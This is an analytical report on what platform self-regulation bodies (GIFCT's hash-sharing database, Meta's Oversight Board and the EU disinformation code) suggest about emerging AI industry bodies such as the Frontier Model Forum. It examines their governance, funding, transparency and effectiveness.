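# What platform self-regulation of content predicts for AI industry bodies

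## The content bodies and why companies created them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to form industry bodies to address the dangers of their products. Leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on safety, in July 2023. In September 2026, press reports described plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Social media companies did something similar for content posted on their services, setting up or signing three arrangements between 2017 and 2020 that are all still running. Through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), firms share signals about terrorist material. The Oversight Board reviews decisions that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes about individual posts. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is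 a set of promises about false information. This report examines what these bodies achieved and how much of their record carries over to AI.

People in the social media and AI industries already connect content bodies with AI. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), and five of GIFCT's 39 members at the end of that year offered AI services. Oversight Board co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* (2026) that the Board would share what it had learned from social media with AI developers.

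### Four terms

Self-regulation means rules that companies write for themselves and apply without a legal duty to do so, such as Facebook's ban on pornography. The legal scholar Kate Klonick points out in *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020) that the company's rules forbid much material that the US constitution protects. Co-regulation means rules that industry drafts, wholly or partly, and that are recognised, audited or enforced under a law. The disinformation code began as self-regulation and moved to co-regulation in July 2025, when it became a Code of Conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms that puts its heaviest duties on the largest services.

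Regulatory threat is the prospect of a burdensome law, which gives companies a reason to act before it passes. If a government announces that it will legislate next year unless firms agree on rules by the summer, the firms have a good reason to agree on some rules by then, though not necessarily strict ones. Free-riding means that a firm benefits from other firms' restraint without showing any restraint itself. Suppose four video sites hire staff to remove terrorist recordings, and parliament is satisfied and drops a bill. A fifth site that hired nobody also escapes the bill.

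A law would fall on the whole industry, so companies share an interest in heading it off, but each does best by free-riding on the others' work. GIFCT has faced a mild version of this problem in its funding. According to its *How is GIFCT funded?* (2022), the four founding companies paid from the start and other members began to contribute only in 2021. GIFCT made dues compulsory in 2025, eight years after its founding, saying this was a more sustainable and equitable way to cover its costs.

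### What governments wanted from platforms

Content moderation is the work of screening, reporting, reviewing and removing posts that break a service's rules. For a long time, American platforms could moderate almost as they chose. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for much of what their users post, and the First Amendment stops the US government from dictating most rules about speech. Facebook kept its detailed internal rules secret for fourteen years, until April 2018.

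Moderators can remove too much or too little. In September 2016 Facebook deleted "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam, and suspended the Norwegian writer who had posted it. The newspaper *Aftenposten* published a front-page open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the company restored the picture. Klonick treats the episode as the moment when Facebook's managers realized that removing content more aggressively would not solve their problem. Governments, however, mostly complained that platforms removed too little.

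The first issue was terrorism. Between 2014 and 2017, Islamic State (ISIS) recruited openly on Twitter, Facebook and other public sites. *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025) cites an estimate of 30,000 fighters from more than 85 countries by December 2015. That month the European Commission, the EU's executive, launched the EU Internet Forum, which brought companies and governments together over terrorist use of the internet. By 2016 the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, the G7 and the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were also pressing the platforms.

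Germany went straight to legislation on hate speech. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required platforms to remove "manifestly illegal" speech within 24 hours of a complaint or face fines. Klonick observes that Facebook's own rules grew stricter and closer to European norms in these years. She attributes this to both public pressure and national speech laws, so her account does not settle how much of the change the German law caused. Critics also accused Facebook of having helped mobs in Myanmar organise violence against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority.

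False information was the last of the three to reach the top of the agenda. After the American election and the British referendum of 2016, the press reported for months on foreign interference through fake news. In March 2018 Facebook acknowledged that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of 87 million users. That was a privacy scandal, but it added to the same distrust. Between 2017 and 2019, the US Senate held five hearings on technology and its effects on speech, elections, terrorism and privacy, and the House held four.

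The European Commission's *Tackling online disinformation* (April 2018) said that platforms had "failed to act proportionately". It reported a survey in which 80% of Europeans said they came across information they believed was false or misleading several times a month or more. It defined disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that is created and spread for gain or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. The definition excludes honest reporting errors, satire and plainly partisan news.

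What remains inside it is still mostly legal speech, which explains much of the form of the EU's response. Germany could order platforms to delete speech that German law already banned. The Commission was dealing with material that freedom of expression generally protects even when it does harm, so a deletion order was a poor fit. It instead asked the industry for a voluntary code by July 2018, with measurable effects by October, and warned that it might propose "actions of a regulatory nature" if the results disappointed.

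### How the three arrangements began

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in June 2017. Six months earlier they had launched a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from files that let firms recognise a file without exchanging it. Fink and Saltman say the companies founded GIFCT because of government pressure and because a recruiter could make contact on a large open platform and then move the conversation to a smaller one, where the first company could not follow. Both hold senior posts at GIFCT, so their account gives the founders' view, though the dates support their claim about government pressure. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed part of his murder of 51 worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. That September New Zealand's prime minister, France's president and the founding companies announced that GIFCT would become an independent organisation,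 and it did so in 2020.

A single company, Facebook (now Meta), created the Oversight Board. Zuckerberg suggested a body "almost like a Supreme Court" in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica disclosure. Fox Business' *Facebook says it will create independent body to monitor offensive content* (2018) reports that he announced a plan in November, while the company was contesting a *New York Times* account of how slowly it had dealt with fake news and Russian interference. The charter followed in September 2019 and the first members in 2020. Klonick considers several possible motives, including goodwill, public relations and having someone else to blame for unpopular decisions, and thinks they may all come down to economics. European fines and American talk of breaking up the company threatened its income, and its advertising business depended on users who trusted it enough to stay.

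The disinformation code came out of a forum that the Commission convened in May 2018. Platforms, social networks and the advertising industry agreed the text on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2018). That was about two months after the Commission's deadline. The 2019 European Parliament elections were close, and the EU's *Action plan against disinformation* called full compliance with the code essential. The threat of legislation was also real by then. MediaWrites, a legal blog, mentioned alongside the new code a recent EU proposal that would require platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of a report.

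### The arrangements side by side

Next to the Frontier Model Forum, the three platform arrangements differ most in what they can decide and in their standing before the law.

| | GIFCT | Oversight Board | Disinformation code | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | June 2017, by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube | Plan in 2018, charter in 2019, first members in 2020, by Facebook | September 2018, by platforms and the advertising industry | July 2023, by leading AI developers |
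| Members | 39 companies at the end of 2025 | Up to 40 part-time reviewers under the 2019 charter | 34 signatories to the 2022 version, more since | Developers of frontier models |
| Who pays | Member companies, with compulsory dues since 2025 | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Each signatory, for its own measures | Member companies, through fees |
| What it can decide | Who may join; each member decides what to remove | Whether a given post stays up; on policy it only recommends | Changes to the commitments; each signatory picks its own | Shared best practices and research plans |
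| Penalty for breach | None in its membership criteria | None beyond Meta's public promise to comply | None in the code itself | None in its public description |
| Legal standing | US charitable non-profit | Private charter and trust | Voluntary at first, a DSA code of conduct since July 2025 | US non-profit of the trade-association type |

None of the four can fine anyone. The Oversight Board has the strongest power, because Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) commits the company to carry out the Board's content decisions promptly. But Facebook granted that power and is the only company bound by it, and local law prevails if it conflicts with a Board decision, as Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019) reported. The disinformation code is the only one of the four with a place in legislation,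 which it gained after almost seven years. Until then, the European Commission set out what it expected of signatories, but each signatory chose its own commitments and was responsible for carrying them out.

GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum resemble each other most. Member companies fund both, and company representatives sit on the boards that run them. GIFCT has the American tax status of a charity, while the Frontier Model Forum has that of a business association, though it states that it does no lobbying. GIFCT's membership requirements include publishing a policy against terrorist activity, letting users appeal against decisions and issuing regular transparency reports. The Frontier Model Forum bases membership on its definition of a frontier model, which must outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A small chat service can therefore qualify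 for GIFCT by changing its conduct, but a small AI developer without a frontier model cannot qualify for the Forum that way.

### Three tests

An industry body can have a budget, a staff and a busy calendar and still make little difference. One test is whether firms act differently than they would have without it, but this is hard to establish. GIFCT can count the hashes in its database, but its members act on matches under their own policies, so you can't tell from the count alone how much material they removed. And a platform that tightened its rules in 2018 was facing German law and bad press as well as its own voluntary promises, so the effect of the promises is hard to separate from the rest.

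Much of the evidence on these bodies comes from the bodies or the companies that pay for them, which makes it harder for outsiders to check. Klonick's study of the Oversight Board's creation is a rarer, more independent source. Facebook let her observe the team that designed the Board, and she taped her interviews, took no money from the company and signed no confidentiality agreement. Even so, she suspected that Facebook hoped her work would lend the project legitimacy.

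The last test is whether the arrangement holds when taking part loses the company money, users or political favour. Support may also weaken because the benefit falls. A firm that joined a body to head off a law has less reason to stay once the law has passed or the threat has faded. X, which helped to found GIFCT when it was still Twitter, left in 2025. According to GIFCT, it did so to concentrate on its internal safety work. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding that year and had told Board members that it might stop paying after 2028. The new money Carozza announced secures the Board's operations through 2028, with no commitment beyond that.

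## Sharing signals between competitors: GIFCT

When X left GIFCT in 2025, it lost access to a shared database that only GIFCT and member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement may use. The database is the most concrete benefit of joining. A firm that finds a terrorist video can use it to warn competitors without sending them the video. Competitors can agree on this fairly easily because they are acting against people outside the industry.

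### One video through the system

According to GIFCT, when a moderator at a member company finds, for example, a recording of an armed group celebrating an attack, the company computes a hash of the file, labels the hash with the reason for including it, and uploads both. It does not share the recording or what it knows about the person who posted it. GIFCT now states that nobody can rebuild the content from its hash, but a year earlier, in its annual report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) wrote only that this would be extremely difficult.

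Some days later a user uploads the same recording to a second member's site. The site's software computes a hash of the upload and checks it against the database. According to GIFCT, a match sends the recording to a human reviewer, and the company then applies its own rules to decide whether to delete it. Adding a hash never triggers a removal on another company's platform. But each company decides how it uses the database, and GIFCT's description includes no requirement that a person review a recording before the company deletes it.

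Many members do not use the database. At the end of 2025, GIFCT named 23 services that used it or were connecting to it, counting Facebook and Instagram separately. TikTok, Snap and Anthropic, which had all joined GIFCT that year, were not among them.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. False matches are therefore almost impossible, but evasion is easy, because saving a video again at slightly lower quality gives it a new hash.

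A perceptual hash is a string of digits that roughly describes what an image looks like. In a simple version, software shrinks a picture to a grid of grey squares and writes 1 for every square brighter than the average and 0 for every darker one. Pictures that look alike produce similar strings. The distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. The company chooses a threshold and counts any distance up to it as a match. For a video, software can do the same with a series of frames.

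Here is an invented example with a grid of sixteen squares:

| Upload | Hash | Distance from the original | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original terrorist image | 1100 1110 0110 0011 | 0 | Match | Match |
| The same image at lower quality | 1100 1110 0111 0011 | 1 | Match | Match |
| A newspaper's picture of the same street | 1100 1010 0010 0001 | 3 | No match | Match |
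| A cropped copy of the original | 1001 1110 0100 0111 | 4 | No match | Match |

With a threshold of 2, the company misses the cropped copy. With a threshold of 4, it catches the copy but also flags the newspaper. A threshold of 3 is worse than either, because it flags the newspaper and still misses the copy. Working systems use much longer hashes, which separate images better, but someone still has to choose a threshold and accept one kind of error or the other.

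Even a low rate of false matches can make most matches wrong, because terrorist videos are rare among uploads. For example, a service that received 100 million uploads a day and wrongly flagged one in a million would get 100 false matches a day. If 50 real copies arrived on the same day, two-thirds of the matches would be wrong. A company with plenty of reviewers could check them, but a small one that deleted every match without review would mostly be deleting innocent posts.

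A correct hash match identifies the images but not why someone posted them. A journalist or a human rights researcher may have good reason to post the same footage that a recruiter posts.

### What may go into the database

At first the founding companies accepted only images and videos from the people and groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS. Governments had already agreed on that list, so the companies did not have to decide who was a terrorist. But the list was narrow, and a white supremacist acting alone would not appear on it.

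GIFCT widened the rules twice. In 2019 it admitted material by attackers who livestreamed or recorded their own violence, whatever their cause. After a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda, such as PDF magazines. A hash can now qualify through the UN list, the type of behaviour in the content, or a link to a particular attack. GIFCT says it set these thresholds at the severe end, where its members broadly agree. It has not tried to write a common definition of terrorism. GIFCT notes on the website of *The Definitions and Legislation Project* that no universally accepted definition exists, and it does not advise members on which groups to designate.

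At the end of 2025, about 92% of hashes had a behavioural label. Of these, 76% were labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, 16% as graphic violence, 6% as recruitment and instruction, and 2% as an imminent and credible threat. The largest category is also the one that depends most on judgement. A threat to attack a named place is fairly easy to recognise in any setting, but whether a video glorifies an attack can depend on the language, the editing and the person sharing it.

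### Christchurch

The Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019 led to the first widening. Fink and Saltman collect the companies' own figures. Facebook reported removing about 1.5 million uploads of the attacker's video in the first 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. The other 300,000 or so, one in five, reached the site before Facebook removed them, and this counts only the copies it found. YouTube reported one upload per second directly after the shooting. Within 48 hours the shared database held more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video.

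The attacker was not on the UN list, so the existing rules excluded this content from the database. GIFCT created a separate label for it, and members hashed the video and shared links and enforcement notes.

That September, the founding companies promised to make GIFCT an independent organisation that would run a permanent framework for responding to attacks, publish an annual transparency report, and release hashing algorithms to help smaller companies join the database. New Zealand and France had meanwhile launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments for governments and companies. By February 2022, 55 national governments and ten online services supported it, according to an overview from GNET, the academic network that GIFCT funds.

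The EU legislated anyway. GNET's overview lists the Terrorist Content Online Regulation among the measures the EU Internet Forum pushed forward.

### The incident protocol

Until September 2025, GIFCT had three levels of response to an attack. Members exchanged information at the lowest level, the Incident. At the two higher levels, the Content Incident and the Content Incident Protocol, they could also add hashes of the attacker's own material. In the cases GIFCT lists, it used the Content Incident Protocol after livestreams. It used the Content Incident twice, after killings in Udaipur, India, and Volgograd, Russia, where the attackers released videos.

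The current framework drops the ranking and sorts attacks by the kind of trace they leave online. A Perpetrator Content Incident applies when the attacker or an accomplice has produced footage or similar material. A Digital Footprint Incident applies when the attacker has a large online presence but made no media as part of the attack. GIFCT issues an Incident Advisory when the facts are still very unclear or the event has no obvious end.

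Only the Perpetrator Content Incident lets members add hashes from the attack. It requires a formal decision by GIFCT's Operating Board, with the executive director involved if necessary. GIFCT then informs members and the relevant governments, and afterwards holds a debriefing with officials and civil society groups. It used this procedure in May 2026 after an attack in San Diego, according to GIFCT's *News & Updates*.

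The shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022 was a hard test of the older version. The gunman livestreamed on Twitch, which said it cut the stream less than two minutes after the violence began, but somebody had already recorded it. GIFCT activated the Content Incident Protocol the same day. Press reports at the time said a copy on Streamable, a small video host that did not join GIFCT until 2024, still got more than three million views before it was removed.

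So a fast response by GIFCT members could not contain a video that had spread to platforms outside the membership. *Platform convergence and the limits of technical solutions to counter online hate*, a review in Tech Policy Press, discusses research by the political scientist Tamar Mitts, who found that extremist content often moves to other services after a single platform bans a group. Firms can also act without being members. The review reports that TamTam, a messaging app that does not belong to GIFCT, removed more than a dozen extremist channels in late 2022.

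By the end of 2025 the database held 46,280 hashes with the Buffalo label, about half as many as the 90,772 for Christchurch. The lower total is weak evidence of progress between 2019 and 2022. The killing in Udaipur has the most hashes, 119,764, and the totals depend on how many altered copies people made, how diligently members hashed them, and how many hashes members later removed. GIFCT treats the continuing additions as a sign that people keep making new versions to evade detection. Views and response times would be a better test of the protocol, but GIFCT gives neither for any attack in its last two annual reports.

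### What GIFCT publishes and what it leaves out

GIFCT's membership grew from 27 companies at the end of 2023 (GIFCT, 2024) to 44 in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). The latest full set of figures covers 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members at year's end | 33 | 39 |
| Hashes in the database | About 2.3 million | About 2.4 million |
| Distinct images, videos and documents | About 408,000 | About 408,000 |
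| Share of hashes with feedback from members | About 2% | About 2% |
| Activations during the year | 7 | 14 |
| Contributions received | $3.21 million | $3.76 million |
| Total spending | $3.31 million | $3.24 million |
| Spending on incident response and the database | $184,000 | $216,000 |

The database grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items did not change. Either most of the new hashes came from further versions of material already in the database, or members removed about as many distinct items as they added, and GIFCT doesn't explain which.

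The doubling of activations is also hard to interpret, because six of the fourteen in 2025 were Incident Advisories, a type GIFCT had only just introduced. Only two of the fourteen, after stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow, allowed members to share hashes, compared with four in 2024. The counts are also a little uncertain. GIFCT's report for 2024 lists seven activations that year, but the table in its report for 2025 lists only five for 2024, omitting Mumbai and Aleppo.

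The largest omission is what happens after a hash enters the database. GIFCT doesn't state in either report how many matches members found, how many posts they removed as a result, or how many matches were wrong. It also gives no distance thresholds or figures for successful appeals. Its membership criteria require each company to report its takedowns in general, but not to count separately those that began with a shared hash.

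### Who runs GIFCT, and who gets in

Three founding companies, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, hold seats on GIFCT's Operating Board by right. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, the ordinary members elect up to two more companies each year, and for 2026 they chose Discord and Twitch. The three founding companies therefore keep a majority. An Independent Advisory Committee of 18 advises the board but cannot overrule it. Civil society must hold most of the committee's seats, and its chair cannot come from a government. Only governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that supports internet freedom, may take part.

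The committee seems to want a closer arrangement. Its chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote in GIFCT's report for 2025 that members unanimously wanted "more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and its board.

GIFCT's funding has also come mainly from its largest companies. From the end of 2021, it suggested contributions based on each company's revenue, with a leadership level above $750,000 and voluntary payments below it. If the three companies now entitled to board seats each paid at least $750,000 in 2024, they supplied at least 70% of that year's contributions. The compulsory dues of 2025 may spread the funding more evenly, but GIFCT has not published how much each company pays.

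An applicant to GIFCT must meet six criteria. Besides the public policy, appeals and transparency reports, it has to show interest in shared technical tools, commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights, and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. GIFCT's staff recommend ways to fill any gaps, and a human rights review follows. GIFCT, its existing members and its board then confirm the new member.

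There is decent evidence that GIFCT changes what firms do. In 2025, six platforms made a public human rights commitment while working with GIFCT's membership staff, and three published their first transparency report. A company can publish a policy and enforce it badly, but a small platform would have had little reason other than GIFCT to write these documents that year.

X has left GIFCT's board. GIFCT's *Governance* page still listed X as a board member in April 2024, but by July 2025, when GIFCT published its report for 2024, the board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. X still appeared among the users of the database, which suggests it gave up its board seat before it gave up its membership.

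The story that GIFCT once refused TikTok is harder to confirm. GIFCT's last two annual reports don't mention a refusal, but they don't name any unsuccessful applicants, so this is weak evidence that it didn't happen. TikTok did take a long time to join. *Announcing Tech Against Terrorism's Newest Member* (Southey, 2022) reported that TikTok had gone through Tech Against Terrorism's mentorship programme by September 2022. GIFCT used that organisation to prepare its own applicants. TikTok took part in a GIFCT working group in 2024 but didn't announce that it was a member until November 2025 (TikTok, 2025).

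Fink and Saltman write that one reason for making GIFCT independent was that companies should no longer assess their peers. Staff now assess companies, but Meta and YouTube, which compete with TikTok for viewers, still sit on the board that confirms new members.

### The content cartel argument

Suppose a large platform wrongly adds the hash of a clip from a documentary about ISIS to the shared database. When users post the clip on other members' sites, it matches the hash. Some members will review the clip, but others will trust the label because the large platform has far more specialists than they do. The film-maker then loses the clip on several sites, has to appeal to each separately, and may never learn that the removals came from one platform's mistake.

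The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" in her 2020 essay *The Rise of Content Cartels*. She worried that platforms acting together can remove speech from much of the internet at once, and that outsiders cannot check their decisions. She accepted that cooperation could be useful but asked for transparency and accountability. That July, Human Rights Watch and other civil society groups raised related concerns in a joint letter to GIFCT, including the secrecy around the database and the influence of governments.

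GIFCT's main answer is that no member has to act on a match, since each decides under its own policies. That is a real safeguard at a company with the staff to use it, but a much weaker one at small companies, which gain most from a ready-made list. GIFCT can't show how often members depart from one another's judgement, because it doesn't report what they do after a match.

It also points to a feedback tool that lets members agree or disagree with a hash's label and inclusion, and all participating members can see the result. Most of the feedback so far expresses agreement. But about 98% of hashes have no feedback, and members choose which ones to comment on, so the share of agreement is not an accuracy rate.

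Old entries are even harder to check. Members delete original files after a set period, partly because privacy law requires it, and nobody can examine a hash without its original. GIFCT gives a missing original as a reason a member might remove a hash, but does not require removal. Hashes protect users' privacy because nobody can turn them back into pictures, but this also stops an outside auditor from looking through the database for mistakes.

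GIFCT has made some changes to its structure in response to criticism. In 2021 it published a human rights assessment that it had commissioned from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. A key recommendation was to widen the board beyond the founders, which the advisory committee had also urged. The board changed its rules in 2024, and GIFCT (2025) announced the first companies elected to the board in December 2025, more than four years after the assessment.

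Progress on the database itself is less clear. In 2024 START, an American terrorism research consortium, led a review of the inclusion criteria for GIFCT. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, START made recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT committed to implementing during 2025. The share of hashes with feedback was about 2% both before and after 2025. GIFCT is also moving its human rights reviews of applicants from BSR to its own staff, which may speed them up but removes an outside check.

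GIFCT's members want to share more than hashes. In 2025 a group of their investigators concluded that terrorists now move between platforms too much for hashes alone to be enough, and GIFCT drafted a non-disclosure agreement under which members could exchange other signals. It plans to look at protocols for sharing web links and at mapping the routes users take between sites. These signals are closer to the threat reports that AI developers pass to one another, and they can concern a person's behaviour as well as a file. GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* recommends safeguards and consultation with human rights specialists. Both will matter more than they did for hashes, because a mistaken hash removes someone's post, possibly from several sites, while a mistaken warning about a user could lead platforms to close that person's accounts.

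## Outside review of one company: Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board can make Meta restore a post it removed by mistake, a power GIFCT lacks over its members, but only on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board's members come from outside Meta and include academics, journalists and former politicians. According to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), it had 20 members in July 2026, half the maximum under its charter.

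### From appeal to ruling

Users can appeal to the Board only after losing an appeal inside Meta, whether Meta removed their own post or refused to remove someone else's. Meta can also refer cases. A committee of Board members picks a few that raise hard questions or affect many people. When Meta learns which posts the committee is considering, it often looks again and admits a mistake, and the Board can then publish a short summary decision.

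If the dispute continues, a panel of five members takes the case, with at least one from the region concerned. The panel questions Meta, invites public comments and drafts a ruling. The draft goes to the whole Board, where a majority can send the case to a new panel. Meta then has seven days to carry out the ruling. In urgent cases the Board can rule within 30 days of accepting a case.

For example, Meta removed two videos filmed on buses under its policy on sexual exploitation, although both had captions about women's safety. One, from an Indian news organisation, showed a woman confronting a man who had allegedly tried to grope her. The other, from Brazil, showed a man holding his clothed genitals beside a female passenger. According to NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta*, Meta restored the posts with age limits and warning screens after the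 Board intervened, and the Board ruled in August 2026 that the removals had been wrong. It also urged Meta to widen its exception for posts that raise awareness of sexual violence.

Meta had to obey the ruling on the two posts, and under the charter it also applies such rulings to identical posts in a similar context where it can. It could reject the advice on the exception but had to reply publicly within 60 days. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's five-year review from December 2025, says that Meta has kept both promises.

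Very few users get a ruling from the Oversight Board. Its *2024 Annual Report* counts 558,235 submissions that year, eight of them from Meta, and 65 decisions, or one decision for about every 8,600 submissions. Thirty-one of the 65 were summary decisions, so there was one full decision for about every 16,400 submissions. These ratios are rough, because one decision can cover several posts and some cases may have begun the year before. The submissions are also a small fraction of the complaints Meta receives. In February 2024 alone, it received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed as hateful conduct. The Board can't correct many individual mistakes, so most of its value has to come from changes in Meta's rules and systems.

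Until 2026 the Board had ruled only on pieces of content, although many users complained about losing whole accounts. That January Meta referred its first account case, about an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that it had permanently disabled. It sent the Board five posts from the account, including threats of violence against a female journalist. SMEX, a digital rights group, reports that the case drew more than 750 public comments. On 4 June the Board upheld the ban but, in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, criticised Meta for leaving two clear threats unreviewed for too long and for delays in handling the account holder's case. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that the Board also recommended a dashboard where users could see their violations and AI's role in moderating their posts.

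### The trust, the company and the money

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, whose trustees oversee Oversight Board LLC, the company that runs the Board's operations. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot take back what it has paid if it dislikes a ruling. But it is not obliged to pay more when the money runs out.

| Announced | Meta's commitment | Intended to fund the Board |
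|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million | For its first years |
| July 2022 | $150 million | For a further period |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year for three years | Through 2027 |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 |

Sources disagree about how much Meta committed in 2024. The Board's annual report describes a $30 million contribution that topped up the trust. Reuters' *Meta s'engage à verser 13 millions de dollars supplémentaires* (2026), citing the Board's blog, reports a promise of at least $30 million a year for three years, or at least $90 million in total. If the larger figure is right, the $13 million added in 2026 is less than half of one year's funding. The trust may still have savings to draw on, but Platformer's sources said that Meta planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, that staff expected more layoffs, and that Meta was referring fewer cases.

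In 2025 the Board's co-chairs, who lead the members that judge Meta, joined the managers of Oversight Board LLC. Stephen Neal, the chair of the trust, presented this as a way to put strategy, budget and operations in one place. The change probably does make the Board easier to run, but the co-chairs now help to manage a budget that depends on Meta's goodwill. A co-chair who has to plan for 2029 has a reason to avoid a quarrel with Meta in 2028, even though Meta can't punish any particular ruling.

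### How much advice Meta follows

According to the Board's annual report, 74% of its 317 recommendations since 2021 "are implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The report's status table, which runs to August 2025, breaks this figure down.

| Status of the recommendation | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
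| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 243, which is 77% of 317 rather than 74%, and all seven add up to 315. The Board doesn't explain either gap. Both are small, but the result depends heavily on what is counted. Outsiders can confirm that Meta fully implemented 19% of the recommendations, and fully or partially implemented 34%. The true figures are probably higher, since Meta may have made changes it never documented, and some of the work in progress will be finished. But the 74% also includes things Meta was already doing, which the Board can hardly take credit for. The number of recommendations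 that Meta omitted or reframed rose from 16 to 26 in a year.

The Board later omitted the qualifications, writing in its five-year review that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* (2026) repeated this claim as evidence of the Board's value.

By Meta's separate count, the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). An appendix gives the status of the 89 on which Meta had news: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and two with no further updates. The appendix covers only one half-year, so 21 is not the total number Meta had completed.

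The appendix labels each recommendation with a commitment, which shows how much of the advice Meta has agreed to follow, and a status, which shows how far the work has progressed. A recommendation can therefore be marked "complete" even though Meta agreed to only part of it, as with all eight of the complete recommendations on transparency.

In one of the eight, from its 2021 ruling on Donald Trump, the Board asked for figures on restricted accounts by region and country. Meta marked this complete based on the reports it publishes under the DSA, which give the breakdown for EU member states. In another case, the Board wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could continue their work with the tool that replaced CrowdTangle, Meta's discontinued service for tracking public posts. Meta closed the item after pointing to improvements in the new tool, but reported no survey.

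Even a recommendation described as "implemented" can have little effect. After violence around Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a framework for measuring its election work and to publish the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had a framework, built on eight "pillars". The Board called this a positive step, though it had not yet seen the framework in use. Sixteen months later, during Brazil's next presidential election, the Board complained that Meta still published no measures of whether its election work was effective. Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026) reports that the Board dismissed counts of archived adverts and removed accounts as generic measures of activity.

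### The Trump suspension and cross-check

On 7 January 2021, the day after a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Facebook suspended his accounts indefinitely. It then referred the case to the Board, which issued its first decisions, on other cases, that month. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected to making it indefinite, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate one. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and let Trump back in early 2023.

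The Board was criticised for sending the decision on Donald Trump's penalty back to Facebook. A good defence is that Facebook had made up a penalty and the Board declined to make up another. Facebook still obeyed an order it might not have liked, in the Board's most prominent case. The Board also advised the company to write a policy for crises, which Meta did in August 2022.

The case also exposed a weakness in the Board's position, since Facebook could withhold information from it. Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including some about how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. Its referral also left out an important programme called cross-check, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before Facebook removed them. The company mentioned the programme only when the Board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation,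 and said that it affected a small number of decisions. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal*, drawing on documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The next month, the Board said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

Facebook then asked the Board for an opinion on the programme. The Board published it in December 2022, with 32 recommendations. It found that rule-breaking posts by people on the cross-check lists could stay up for days awaiting review, when a post gets most of its views. Meta admitted to the Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. It changed how it compiled and audited the lists, and reported that resolution time for 90% of the reviews created in the first half of 2023 had fallen by 96% from the previous half-year.

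Cross-check is the best example of the Board improving a system inside Meta, though the evidence for the improvement is Meta's own data. The Board learned the scale of the programme from the press, which shows that even a reviewer with independent judgement can miss problems the company hasn't mentioned if it depends on the company for information.

Cross-check came up again in October 2026, after Meta's automated systems disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, shortly before the US midterm elections. Meta apologised. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), the Board said that No Kings accounts belonged in cross-check, which would probably have prevented the error. Meta had also wrongly deactivated some campaign adverts for Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, days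 before a runoff.

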